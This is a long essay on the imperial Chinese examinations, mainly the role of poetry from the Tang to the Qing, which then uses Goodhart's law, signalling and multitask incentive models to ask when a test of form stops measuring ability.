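In *Keju, Not Violence*, Erik Wang (2025) disputes what such percentages mean, partly because Tackett counted a man as part of the network even if he or his children married into it after he had become successful. (Keju is the Chinese name for the examination system.) Wang reclassified the chief ministers by their fathers and earlier ancestors, which moved about a quarter of those Tackett had placed in the network outside it. They included Zhang Yue and Zhang Jiuling, two chief ministers of the early eighth century.

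Wang's other objection is that a family's share of high posts is different from its members' chance of getting one. Rich families had more surviving sons. Wang uses the numbers of sons in the epitaphs to estimate that the great families grew to 2.7 times their early size relative to other families in the sample. If they still held about 70 per cent of the top posts, as earlier studies found, each member's advantage must have shrunk. This is a good argument about individual chances, but it is consistent with Tackett's claim that most chief ministers came from a small circle.

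Historians have also overestimated how many graduates came from great families, because the surviving names are a biased sample. By one modern count, about 6,585 men passed the jinshi during the Tang, and scholars know the names of fewer than 40 per cent. The *Old Tang History* names nine grandsons of the official Yang Yuling who passed examinations but did nothing else of note, because its biography of Yang lists his descendants. An earlier count based on such sources found that 76 per cent of graduates came from eminent families. Among graduates in the epitaphs, Wang found that 25 per cent had a father and grandfather who had both reached the fifth rank, and that 39 per cent came from prominent branches.

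Counting the graduates among chief ministers would not show how much a degree improved a man's chance of reaching the top posts, so Wang estimated that effect, after allowing for family background. The figures for the last three posts cover only the middle and late Tang.

| Post | Average chance in the sample | Added by a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Chief minister | 1.7% | 6.5 points |
| Hanlin academician, who drafted edicts for the emperor | 1.2% | 6.3 points |
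| Finance commissioner | 0.9% | 2.7 points |
| Military governor | 7.4% | about 11 points |

If the examinations mainly identified good writers, graduates should have had a larger advantage in becoming academicians than in becoming finance commissioners, and they did. A degree raised a man's chance of becoming an academician by about five times the average chance, and his chance of running the finances by about three times the average. The advantage in finance is still large for a job that, as Wang notes, relied more on abilities the examinations could not directly measure. Graduates may have been capable men in general, or their degrees may have helped them get appointed whether they were capable or not.

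### Why promotion is a poor measure of ability

The high ranks that jinshi reached cannot alone prove that the examiners chose well, because the degree itself could advance a career. If the Ministry of Rites had secretly drawn its fifteen new jinshi by lot every year, the whole empire would still have learned their names within days, and powerful men would still have wanted them as sons-in-law and subordinates. They would probably have risen faster than the candidates who were not drawn, and a regression on their epitaphs would have shown a benefit from the degree.

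The growing value of a degree is ambiguous for the same reason. Examiners may have become better at recognising ability, or the title may have become more prestigious as more senior officials held it and favoured men like themselves. Wen and colleagues write that "performance mattered more" as lineage mattered less, but they measured performance by whether a man passed the examination.

Even if every graduate had governed well, the rejected candidates might have governed just as well. Their ability to govern is as hard to study as their poems. Zheng Lang lost his degree in the retest of 821 but still got the chance to govern, becoming chief minister in the 850s. But he is a poor test, because he was Zheng Tan's younger brother and had other ways to rise.

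The most useful comparison would be between men who narrowly passed and men who narrowly failed but later held similar posts. Historians would need the examiners' marks to identify these men and an independent record of their work in office. The Tang government graded its officials every year, so such a record once existed, but only scattered results survive. With a fuller set, along with local tax receipts, population figures and appeals against officials' rulings, historians could compare graduates with other officials. They would have to compare men who served in similar districts, since a graduate sent to a rich and peaceful county could look more able than he was.

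The epitaphs cannot fill this gap. Skaff (2015), in another review of *The Destruction of the Medieval Chinese Aristocracy*, compares them to modern obituaries because they follow fixed conventions, and notes that they leave out demotions and exile. The families who paid for them had no reason to record that an official had governed badly.

Zheng Tan's charge therefore remains unproved, and so does the opposite claim that the examination found the best men. There is better evidence that it gave some men a way to advance that depended less on their fathers. If the court wanted to widen its choice of officials, the examination partly succeeded, whatever the poem contributed.

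### Did the examination cause the flowering of Tang poetry?

The thirteenth-century critic Yan Yu thought Tang poetry was better than that of his own dynasty, the Song, because the Tang had selected officials by poetry and so many men made a special study of it. The Kangxi emperor of the Qing took a similar view in his 1707 preface to the *Complete Tang Poems*. In *康熙帝推崇唐诗的“文治”象征意义*, a study of the emperor's enthusiasm for Tang verse, 于 and 刘 quote his claim that the Tang had selected men by tonal rules from its founding, which made them concentrated and diligent in their studies. The practice actually began some sixty years after the founding. The emperor had reason to like the idea, since he had set a rhapsody and a poem in a special examination in 1679.

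Wang Shizhen, a sixteenth-century critic, rejected Yan Yu's theory because good examination poems were rare. He treated Qian Qi's poem on the Xiang spirit and Li Gong's on the Rainbow Skirt as extraordinary exceptions. Stephen Owen, a historian of Chinese literature, calls what candidates had to write "very bad poetry, highly stylized poetry" in *Introduction to Tang Poetry*, a series of short films from Columbia University. But bad examination poems do not refute Yan Yu, because a man could write a dull poem in the examination hall and use the same training to write a good one at home.

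The dates are a more serious problem for Yan Yu. Owen (1981), in *The Great Age of Chinese Poetry*, places the formation of the High Tang style, the most admired in Chinese poetry, between about 715 and 725. By Fu Xuancong's dating, the poem became a standard part of the jinshi only around 742, when Wang Wei and Li Bai were about forty and Du Fu was thirty. If anything, the influence may have gone the other way. The article *唐代诗赋取士制度形成的原因* lists the flourishing of Tang poetry among the causes of the poetry examination.

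Owen dates the introduction of poetry to the examination to 680 and thinks it strongly encouraged interest in poetic craft. Poetry probably wasn't a general requirement that early, but some candidates, like Zu Yong, wrote poems before the 740s, and anyone who might be asked for one had some reason to practise. A later general requirement is unlikely to have caused the first flowering of Tang poetry, but it could well have influenced Bai Juyi and Du Mu, who grew up when every jinshi candidate normally had to write a poem.

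Owen's history gives several other causes. In the seventh century, poetry had been mainly a polite accomplishment of the court, with narrow rules about subject and language. Then Zhang Yue and Zhang Jiuling, who came from relatively modest families, became ministers and supported most of the famous poets of the Kaiyuan period. In 722 an edict against the large entourages of imperial princes closed the old route to a poetic reputation. Friends of similar rank increasingly exchanged poems without courtly formality. The examination may have contributed indirectly, because Owen names it as one of the ways Empress Wu and her favourites promoted poets of humbler birth, including Zhang Yue and Zhang Jiuling.

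The new poetry also had qualities that examiners seldom asked for. In a frontier song by Wang Han, who passed the jinshi in 710, soldiers far from home hear a flute playing a parting tune at night and think of Chang'an. Owen admires the poem because it states this plainly and leaves readers to infer the soldiers' longing. Wang Han did not learn this restraint by writing examination poems that ended with a plea for a job.

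Owen calls the social verse of the upper circle in Chang'an "capital poetry". It favoured regulated forms, much like the verse candidates practised. He writes that the greatest poets of the age, except Wang Wei, worked at least partly outside it. Li Bai never sat the jinshi and Du Fu failed it. Owen finds the greatest personal poetry in the tradition of exile, where poets could write about doubt, suffering and dislike of office, subjects that courtly manners discouraged. He also thinks a single recognised standard helped, because poets could depart from it in their own ways. An examination in regulated verse may have reinforced that standard without producing the poets who departed from it.

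Yan Yu's comparison between dynasties is also weak, because the Song tested candidates in verse for much of its history too. If the requirement had been enough to produce great poetry, he should have found less fault with Song poetry.

The examination probably did more to increase the number of people who could write a correct poem. The many men who failed to earn the jinshi degree kept what they had learned. Mingjing candidates and men with hereditary privileges could do without this skill, so Owen's view, as Columbia University presents it, is too broad in saying that anyone hoping to rise in government needed at least technical competence in verse.

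Outside the jinshi examination, Tang hosts expected their guests to write poems at parties, friends wrote them at farewell banquets, and a visitor who found a recluse away from home might leave one at his door. Owen thinks such occasions required much better poetry than the examination did. Even without the examination, an ambitious man would have had good reason to learn to write verse, so the surviving poems cannot show how much of the general level of skill came from preparing for it.

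## What happened when poetry was removed and later restored?

The suspension of the 830s affected a single examination. Later dynasties left poetry out for decades or centuries, so there is much more evidence of what candidates did instead. None of these changes isolates the effect of removing poetry, because the courts usually changed other things at the same time.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1071 | The Song replaces the poem and rhapsody with essays on the classics |
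| 1087 | The poem and rhapsody return |
| 1094 | The court removes them again |
| 1128 | They return for good, as one of two tracks |
| 1313 | The Yuan decides to restart the examinations without them |
| 1757 | The Qing restores the poem |
| 1905 | The Qing abolishes the examinations |

### Papers without names

The Song dynasty (960–1279) first changed how examiners marked. From 992 officials covered candidates' names in the palace examination, and from 1015 clerks recopied papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Okuno's *挙子業における詩* (2010), a study of poetry's place in examination study, describes how these measures led to the end of presented scrolls in 1041. The changes made it harder for patrons to help candidates, but they also stopped examiners from looking at a candidate's earlier work, as Wei Zhi had done in the 740s.

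An examiner who knows nothing about a candidate may rely more on faults he can point to. Xu Jie (2012) tells several stories that fit this in *The Changes of the Cultural System in the Years of Qiandao and Chunxi*, a study of the Song rhapsody. In 1163 Lou Yao wrote the best rhapsody but used a taboo character, which should have failed him, and the chief examiner had to petition the throne to get him into the third class. When the poet Yang Wanli was marking in Hunan, his colleagues wanted to put one essay first, but he rejected it because it contained a shorthand form of a character. He said people would laugh at examiners who passed a man who wrote like that. If a clerk had recopied the paper, the mistake may have been the clerk's.

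Emperor Xiaozong complained in 1179 that examiners chose by points without looking closely at the quality of the writing, and that this made the result a matter of luck.

All this happened well over a century after officials began covering candidates' names. Jia Zhi had made much the same complaint in 763, when examiners could still see whose paper they were marking. Anonymity did not stop a good examiner from recognising good work. In 1057 Ouyang Xiu, the leading prose writer of the day, wanted to rank one unnamed essay first, but he suspected that his follower Zeng Gong had written it and ranked it second to be safe. The author was Su Shi, who was twenty and would soon be more famous than either of them. Anonymous marking may well have made small faults matter more, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes.

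The evidence is better for its effect on what candidates wrote outside the examination. Dai Biaoyuan, who passed near the end of the Song, recalled that poetry had almost died out among ambitious men once examiners stopped choosing by reputation. Candidates no longer needed good poems to make their names, as they had in the Tang, and only had to write a passing paper. By then the rhapsody usually counted for more than the poem.

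### Wang Anshi's reform

Ouyang Xiu had wanted to keep poetry but have examiners mark it last. In 1044 he complained that candidates copied phrases out of encyclopaedias and patched them into verse. He argued that examiners who marked the policy essays first could eliminate ignorant candidates before reading any poems. This reversed the Tang order. The court adopted the change that year but soon dropped it.

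Wang Anshi, who led a sweeping reform of government under Emperor Shenzong, went further. In 1069 he proposed removing writing that depended on tonal faults and parallel couplets, so that students could focus on the meaning of the classics. Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai news magazine, connects this with his wish to unify the country's morals and customs. It also notes that Wang, a fine poet himself, had attacked selection by poetry in two poems about marking papers. The palace examination dropped verse in 1070, and the ministry's examination followed in 1071.

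Su Shi opposed the change. He asked what harm poetry had done, since countless men had become famous ministers through it since the Tang. This is a weak argument, because ambitious men had few other routes to high office. But in the same memorial he conceded that poems were useless for government and said policy essays were equally useless. Candidates already compiled digests of likely questions and copied from them in the examination, changing the beginning and end, and examiners could not tell.

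His best point was that policy essays were easy to learn because they had no fixed rules, and hard to mark accurately because they had no tonal faults or couplets to check. The argument applies just as well to Wang's essays on the classics. It concerns how reliable the marking was, and does not show whether the marks measured anything an official needed.

### What candidates did instead

In 1075 the government issued new commentaries on three of the classics, written by Wang and his colleagues, and these became the standard answers. Su Shi wrote in 1086 that literature had never been in such decline. He said that Wang's own writing was not necessarily bad, but that Wang liked to make everybody else the same as himself. He compared the results to objects knocked out of a mould.

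According to a famous story, Wang came to agree, saying late in life that he had meant to turn rote learners into scholars and had not expected to turn scholars into rote learners. The source is the *Houshan tancong*, a collection of notes by Chen Shidao, who explains that candidates recited Wang's commentaries without understanding them. Chen belonged to Su Shi's circle and disliked Wang's teaching so much that he gave up the examinations. He may have heard the remark from somebody reliable, but it fits his own opinions so well that there is reason to doubt it.

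The censor Liu Zhi (not the Tang guards officer whose name is spelled the same in English) gave a more useful account in 1086. Examiners took topics for poems and rhapsodies from all the classics, the philosophers and the histories, so they seldom repeated one. A candidate for the new examination answered questions on one classic of his choice, so he could list every passage likely to come up and write his answers in advance. The Tang masked-text paper had the same weakness.

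Liu was a political opponent of Wang, but Ye Mengde, who had risen under the reform party, described the same narrowing. He wrote that before 1071 every student began by reading all five classics, and even old men without degrees could still quote them. Afterwards, parents had their sons taught just one. The reform had removed poetry so that candidates would study the classics, but if Ye was right, they ended up knowing fewer of them.

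Su Shi's parable of the sun, *日喻说*, criticizes both selection by verse and selection by the classics. A man born blind asks what the sun is like, and someone tells him it is round like a brass plate. He strikes a plate and hears it ring, so when he later hears a bell, he takes it for the sun. Su goes on to say that men selected by verse had studied widely without seeking the Way, while men selected by the classics sought the Way but neglected study.

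Essays on government raised another difficulty, since an examiner could mark the opinion instead of the writing, whereas a tonal fault in a poem would count as a fault whoever was in power. *北宋太學蘇嘉案考釋* (朱, 2013) examines a case from about 1071. A teacher at the Imperial University set a question about two earlier rulers who had changed the laws, and a student named Su Jia fiercely attacked both. The teachers gave him a top mark. Wang and his allies took the essay as an attack on their own reforms and replaced teaching staff.

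### Bringing it back

The court restored poetry in 1087, after a gap of sixteen years, and had trouble finding people to teach it. In 1088 an official named Ding Zhi reported that the teachers at the university and in the prefectures had mostly qualified through essays on the classics and did not understand verse. He wanted the court to look for older men who had passed the examination before poetry was removed.

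Su Shi celebrated the restoration with a rhapsody about rhapsodies. He wrote that a single character could reveal whether a writer was skilful, and that an examiner needed rules just as a carpenter needs a marking line.

The second removal lasted more than thirty years, and its effects persisted after verse was restored. In 1156, nearly three decades after the restoration, candidates still wrote verse so badly that the court ordered the state printers to issue a standard rhyme book. Since 1128 candidates had been able to choose between verse and the classics. An attempt to combine the two was unpopular, and in 1161 an official complained that old classicists could not follow the tonal rules and young poets could not explain the classics.

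Candidates also needed models to imitate, and many chose Su Shi, who had himself criticized Wang for making writers fit a single mould. The twelfth-century poet Lu You recorded a saying that a man who knew Su's writing well would eat mutton, while one who did not would eat vegetable soup.

### After the Song fell

The Mongols conquered northern China in 1234 and took the Song capital in 1276. Under their rule the regular examinations stopped for about eighty years in the north and forty in the south. If men had kept writing poetry because they were preparing for the examinations, they should have written less of it after the examinations stopped.

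Writers in the south seem to have written more poetry after the examinations stopped. Liu Chenweng noted that after twelve years without them, poetry was flourishing more than ever, and other writers agreed. Okuno explains this using the writers' accounts of their earlier lives. Huang Geng had studied for the examinations since childhood and had no time to polish a poem. When they stopped, he felt like a frog that had got out of its well. Zhang Junxin once showed his poems to a local scholar, who asked whether he meant to take them to the Ministry of Rites. Zhang was so ashamed that he threw them away and went back to practising rhapsodies. He wrote poetry freely only after the examinations ended.

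Something similar had happened in the north before the conquest, under the Jin dynasty, whose examiners read little except the rhapsody. Candidates avoided writing ordinary poems because they thought it would spoil their technique. Somebody asked the teacher of Yuan Haowen, later the best poet of the dynasty, why he was wasting a candidate's time on verse. The teacher answered that he taught the boy poetry to keep him from turning into an examination candidate. Yuan eventually passed the examination at thirty-two.

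This counts against the idea that testing a skill necessarily encourages people to practise it for its own sake. But most of the southern evidence comes from prefaces to poetry collections, whose writers had reason to say that poetry was thriving. The examinations also ended when the dynasty fell, and men who had lost their country and careers had other reasons to write poetry. Ouyang Xuan, who also described the revival, thought that much of the verse of the first fifty years still had the habits of examination prose.

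When the Mongol Yuan dynasty decided in 1313 to restart the examinations, its ministers left poetry out. Much like Tang critics before them, they argued that the classics taught men to improve themselves and govern others, while verse was only ornamental and had made scholars showy since the Sui and Tang.

### The eight-legged essay

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) also left poetry out of its examinations. The first and most important paper was an essay on a passage from the classics, a kind of writing Wang had introduced so that candidates could forget about form. The essay gradually acquired a form as strict as that of regulated verse. Yun lists the parts of the finished essay, following a 1974 study by Tu.

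| Part | What the candidate did |
|---|---|
| *Poti*, breaking open the topic | Showed that he knew where the passage came from |
| *Chengti*, receiving the topic | Developed it a little, without giving away what followed |
| *Qijiang*, opening discourse | Began to speak in his own voice |
| *Qibi*, opening legs | Built up the argument, keeping something in reserve |
| *Xiaogu*, small legs | Brought in the main theme |
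| *Zhongbi*, middle legs | Stated his most important ideas at full strength |
| *Houbi*, rear legs | Elaborated them |
| *Dajie*, grand conclusion | Brought the essay to a close |

The "legs" were matched passages, normally in pairs. Four of the essay's eight parts each contained a pair, which made eight legs. This brought back parallelism, one of the two things Wang had wanted to remove in 1069. The form also gave examiners something definite to check, which Su Shi had said they would lack without poetry.

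It also gave candidates something to memorise. *痛打"时文鬼"* (Yang Nianqun, 2017), a defence of the examinations, quotes the seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu, who wrote that bookshops printed successful essays after each examination. According to Gu, a boy who could recite a few dozen and alter them slightly could win a degree, while slower men grew old without one. His contemporary Huang Zongxi wrote that examiners judged candidates on the classics paper, mainly on its first essay, and looked at the later papers only as a formality.

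For the lowest tests, examiners tried to prevent copying by joining scraps of unrelated sentences from the classics into a single topic, which no printed essay was likely to fit. This was meant to stop candidates from rehearsing, but they now had to learn tricks for linking the scraps, and these could be rehearsed too. Tang examiners had got much the same result when they made the masked text harder.

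### The poem returns under stricter rules

In 1757 the Qianlong emperor of the Qing put a poem back into the regular examinations. Candidates and examiners were poorly prepared for it, and teachers went back to Tang examination poems for models. The new poem kept the Tang five-syllable line and tonal pattern but had sixteen lines instead of the usual twelve. All eight rhymes had to be level-tone words from the one rhyme category the examiner assigned. Tang candidates had often opened by repeating the topic, but Qing candidates were required to use at least three words of it in the first four lines, where they also showed that they knew its source.

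The poem presented its ideas in the same order as the eight-legged essay. Mao Qiling, an early Qing scholar, had argued that the essay descended from the Tang poem, and that a candidate should learn to write verse by reading good poets. Jin Shen, an official and teacher, treated the poem as a branch of the essay. He thought an ordinary student could break down the topic and develop it by the essay's rules, and didn't need to study other kinds of verse.

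A poem by Lu Zhenzhuang shows how this worked. Its topic came from a Li Bai poem about the women of Chang'an beating cloth by moonlight for husbands at the frontier. Lu's opening suggests the scene, and lines 3 and 4 use three of the topic's five words. The middle couplets describe the cold clothes, the women's tired arms and the men far away. Li Bai's poem ends with the question of when the war will be over, while Lu's ends with dispatches announcing victories and songs proclaiming peace.

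Yun checked 26 Qing poems against six rules and found that 18 (69 per cent) followed all six, while 12 of the 28 Tang poems followed all five rules that applied to them. Every Qing poem had the right length and followed the essay's structure. Six did not use enough words of the topic near the beginning, and three had tonal faults. Two of the eight poems that broke a rule were by the Qianlong emperor, who was not an examination candidate.

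Yun chose prize-winning poems and others that scholars had already studied, so this comparison too leaves out the men who failed. A few cases are also doubtful. Both poems on "spring rain like ointment" break the rule about topic words, which may mean that examiners applied it loosely. Yun identifies a rhyme from the wrong category in a poem by Lu Runxiang but counts it as correct in the final tally. The rhyme is probably a copying error, because *gang* ("ridge") looks very like *lan* ("mist"), which belongs to the right category and makes better sense. Even so, the difference from the Tang is large enough to suggest that Qing candidates followed the rules more carefully.

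By the time poetry was restored, the spoken language had moved further from the rhyme books. Candidates were required to keep to one rhyme category. In 1886 a candidate named Bai Chao failed to do this, and the scholar Yu Yue traced the mistake to Bai's dialect. The rule had come to test whether candidates had memorised how words sounded a thousand years earlier.

### Abolition and a defence

By the 1890s, after military defeats by foreign powers, reformers blamed the examinations for China's weakness. Kang Youwei, the best known of them, told the emperor in 1898 that the eight-legged essay was to blame for the loss of Taiwan and Liaodong, which Japan had demanded after its victory in 1895. This was an exaggeration, like Jia Zhi's claim that the old examinations had caused An Lushan's rebellion. Kang asked the court to abolish the essay, the poem and the test of fine handwriting, and to use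 policy essays instead. Zhang Zhidong, a more cautious reformer, wanted to keep essays on the classics without the eight-legged form, and to put them last, after papers on Chinese history and on the modern world. The court abolished the eight-legged essay in 1901 and the examinations themselves in 1905.

Yang thinks reformers like Kang taught later generations to mistake the system's worst paper, the eight-legged essay, for the whole system. Yang argues that the essay mattered most in the lower tests and that candidates needed wider knowledge as they rose. The palace examination, the last stage, consisted only of policy questions. One question in 1811 was how to control the Yellow River while keeping the grain transport moving. Jiang Liyong, who came first, identified the silting of one river junction as a main cause of flooding and proposed where to build dykes and how to divide the water.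 Provincial candidates faced questions on flood control, granaries and local taxes. Yang also argues that abolishing the examinations did lasting harm, because it closed the path from study to office and broke up the educated gentry who had spoken for the countryside.

Jiang's answer shows that a successful candidate could know a good deal about rivers. But most candidates had to get through the essays before they were asked about rivers, and Yang's best examples come from the very few at the top. Zhong Yulong, who sat the examinations in the last years of the system, remembered that a good first paper was nearly enough to pass the provincial test, and that the later papers only had to be free of faults.

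Examiners also reused policy questions. From the 1820s to the 1860s, they kept asking why a system of neighbourhood policing had failed under Wang Anshi but succeeded under a Ming official, Wang Shouren. Yang admits that most candidates gave stock answers. Long Qirui and Chongqi, who came first in the palace examinations of 1841 and 1865, both replied that success depended less on the law than on the man who applied it.

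## When does a test that rewards form stop measuring ability?

Chinese candidates learned to produce stock answers on verse, the classics and government, so a test's subject alone cannot explain why it stops measuring ability. Economists and statisticians have found the same problem in banks, schools and factories. Their work suggests that much depends on how people acquire the skill that earns marks, and on who can acquire it most easily.

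### Two warnings from the 1970s

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper with those of a 1975 conference. Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the quantity of one kind of money, and tries to control spending by limiting that kind. The relation may then break down because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, according to an encyclopaedia entry that McIntyre (2000) quotes.

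Goodhart's law is now better known in a general form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a year later. The general form is stronger than Goodhart's own, which says only that a regularity will tend to collapse, wording he repeated in a paper he co-wrote in 2023. The popular version allows no exceptions, so taken literally it implies that any examination people want to pass is a bad measure.

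The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar warning in the mid-1970s. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). His second point goes further than Goodhart, because it implies that an examination could make candidates' education worse as well as stop measuring their ability.

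One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned more if the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the aim.

### Four mechanisms

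Neither law explains how a measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example in an examination |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing good luck and other errors. | Some of the top candidates happened to know the topic. |
| Extremal | A relation that holds among ordinary scores fails among extreme ones. | People with large vocabularies have usually read a lot, but the person with the largest may have memorised a dictionary. |
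| Causal | The authority raises the score, or something behind it, without raising ability. | A ministry gives every candidate a rhyme book. Their rhymes improve, but no longer show who has read widely. |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure. | Candidates learn a dozen verses that contain all the hardest masked passages. |

The regressional kind is unavoidable. If a score is ability plus random error, a very high score probably includes some luck, so the candidate's ability is usually lower than the score. High scorers are still more able on average, so the test remains useful. Tang critics mainly complained about the adversarial kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant think is closest to Campbell's warning.

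The damage a stricter pass mark does depends on how common very large scoring errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose a few candidates have bought the questions and score far above what anyone could manage honestly. A very high pass mark will then select mostly cheats. Raising it further achieves nothing if the cheats are as able as everybody else, and makes the result worse if the weakest candidates are the most likely to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a mathematical example of the second case, in which the largest errors go with the lowest ability and the average ability of those selected falls towards its minimum as the pass mark rises.

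### Where the effort goes

Candidates have limited time, and a test that rewards one skill can draw time away from others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this effect for employees with several tasks. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills on the test.

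In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the employer can measure, and higher-order thinking, which the employer cannot. The teacher chooses the mix that leaves the most after subtracting the cost of the effort from the pay. Knowing this, the employer sets a bonus for measured results. The best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher puts more effort into it. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, and it can fall to zero even when the employer can measure basic skills perfectly. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task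 also encourages work on the unmeasured one.

Much of the dispute over Tang poetry is about the sign of C₁₂. The critics thought it was positive, because every hour spent on verse was an hour lost to the classics. Vedal's view that the poem tested reading implies that it was negative, since wide reading would make composition easier and so give candidates who wanted to compose well a reason to read. Phrase books weakened that incentive, because candidates could take wording from them without doing the reading.

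Holmstrom and Milgrom's most striking remedy is a fixed wage with no bonus. It works in their model because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. The Tang court could not use this remedy on candidates, because it had to turn nearly all of them away. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The nearest Tang equivalent would have been to choose edict drafters by their compositions and county officials by some other test.

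### Why a useless skill can reveal ability

An examiner may use poems only to find out who is able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that even a skill with no use in the job can provide this information if abler people can acquire it with less time, mental strain or money.

Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell two groups of workers apart. The less able produce 1 and the abler produce 2. Education adds nothing to what they produce, but each unit of it costs the less able 1 and the abler only a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with the required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, the choice looks like this:

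| | Wage minus cost, with education | Wage without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 | None |
| Abler | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 units |

The employer's rule then sorts everybody correctly. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work equally well, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 would only increase the burden on the abler group. If the groups are the same size, an employer who ignored education could pay everyone 1.5, and even the abler workers would be better off. A test can therefore select perfectly and still waste a great deal of effort, so Tang critics could have been right about the wasted years even if they were wrong about the men who passed.

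Education no longer separates the two groups if it costs them the same, because they will then make the same choice. Spence showed that an education requirement can survive even then, though the employer learns nothing from it. Workers still meet the requirement because they would lose more in wages by ignoring it than they would save.

His formulas also show that if a cheap textbook halved the cost for the less able only, the two groups would face the same cost and the signal would disappear. If it halved the cost for both, the employer could restore the sorting by asking for between 2 and 4 units. Tang examiners who kept making the masked text harder were trying something similar. This probably worked badly because the memory verses helped men who had not read the book the most.

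How hard it is to learn a form can also depend on things other than ability. If tutors make verse easier for the rich to learn, an examination in verse will select the rich by the same mechanism.

### When candidates differ in their skill at preparing

Some people are better than others at working out what a test rewards. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call this skill gaming ability. In their model, a person's score is what he would have scored naturally plus a boost, which grows with his gaming ability and with how heavily the decision depends on the score. When Spence's condition holds and people differ only in the ability of interest, the score can reveal that ability fully. When gaming ability also varies, an examiner cannot tell from the score whether a candidate is good or just well prepared.

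Frankel and Kartik (2019) found in *Muddled Information* that as the incentive to score well grows, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. Examiners could therefore have learned less from the same poem as the jinshi became more valuable, even if they never changed how they marked it.

Frankel and Kartik propose giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In a hypothetical example, a weight of 0.7 fits the scores that candidates produce when that weight is used, but a weight of 0.6 leads to better decisions because candidates game the test less. In the 740s, Wei Zhi in effect gave the examination less weight by reading candidates' earlier writings before they sat it.

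Gaming does less harm when everyone can do it equally well. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that if a given change takes everyone the same effort, and that effort depends only on the size of the change, all scores rise by the same amount. An examiner can subtract the increase and recover the original scores, although everyone has wasted some effort. By this reasoning, a phrase book that every candidate owned and used equally well would distort the ranking less than one that circulated among a few.

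Some preparation also makes people better at the job. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to automated decisions, distinguishes gaming from real improvement. A student who moves to a weaker school to get a better class rank is gaming an admissions rule, while one who studies more is improving. An admissions office that tries to suppress every response to its rule will discourage studying too.

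### An illustration with numbers

A simple model combines these ideas, using illustrative figures rather than estimates for the Tang. Candidates' ability, A, and formal skill, F, each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate with an ability of 1 is abler than about 84 per cent of candidates. The score is a weighted sum of A and F, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

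The examiner passes the top 2 per cent, whose scores average 2.42. Their average ability is 2.42 multiplied by the correlation between score and ability. This correlation is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect test, so the men selected would have an average ability of 0 in the first case and 2.42 in the second.

| Weight on A | Weight on F | Correlation of A and F | Correlation of score and A | Average ability of those who pass |
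|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.5 | 0.685 | 1.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.822 | 1.99 |

In the first two rows, formal skill is unrelated to ability. When form dominates the score, the average ability of the men who pass falls by half.

The third row keeps the form-heavy weights, but abler men now tend to have more formal skill. Ability therefore affects the score both directly, through its own weight, and indirectly, through form, for a total of 0.3 + 0.954 × 0.5 = 0.777. The weighted sum also varies more than before, with a standard deviation of 1.134, and dividing 0.777 by 1.134 gives a correlation of 0.685 between score and ability. This test selects abler men than the one in the first row, although it gives ability half as much weight. A correlation of about 0.38 between A and F would be enough to match the first row.

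A test of form can therefore select well as long as formal skill is hard to acquire and tied to ability. It fails when candidates can acquire the skill without the ability. If manuals and tutors broke the connection completely, the average ability of successful candidates would drop from 1.66 to 0.73, even if examiners marked exactly as before. Even when the connection holds, giving ability more weight would improve the result (last row).

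A positive correlation between the goal and the rest of the score helps here, because the examiner passes a fixed share of candidates and so raises the pass mark as scores spread out. Majka and El-Mhamdi's finding that such a correlation lowers the goal appears to conflict with this, but they consider everyone above a fixed score and assume that the goal varies more than the rest.

Their work also explains why a successful test can look poor to somebody who sees only the graduates. With normal distributions, raising the pass mark keeps raising the average ability of those who pass, but their scores become less correlated with their ability. They call this benign Goodhart. In the first row of the table, the correlation falls from 0.6 among all candidates to about 0.24 among the top 2 per cent. A historian who had marks for all the graduates but none of the failures would find only a weak relation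 between marks and performance in office, even if the examination had chosen well.

### Consistent marking and the right target

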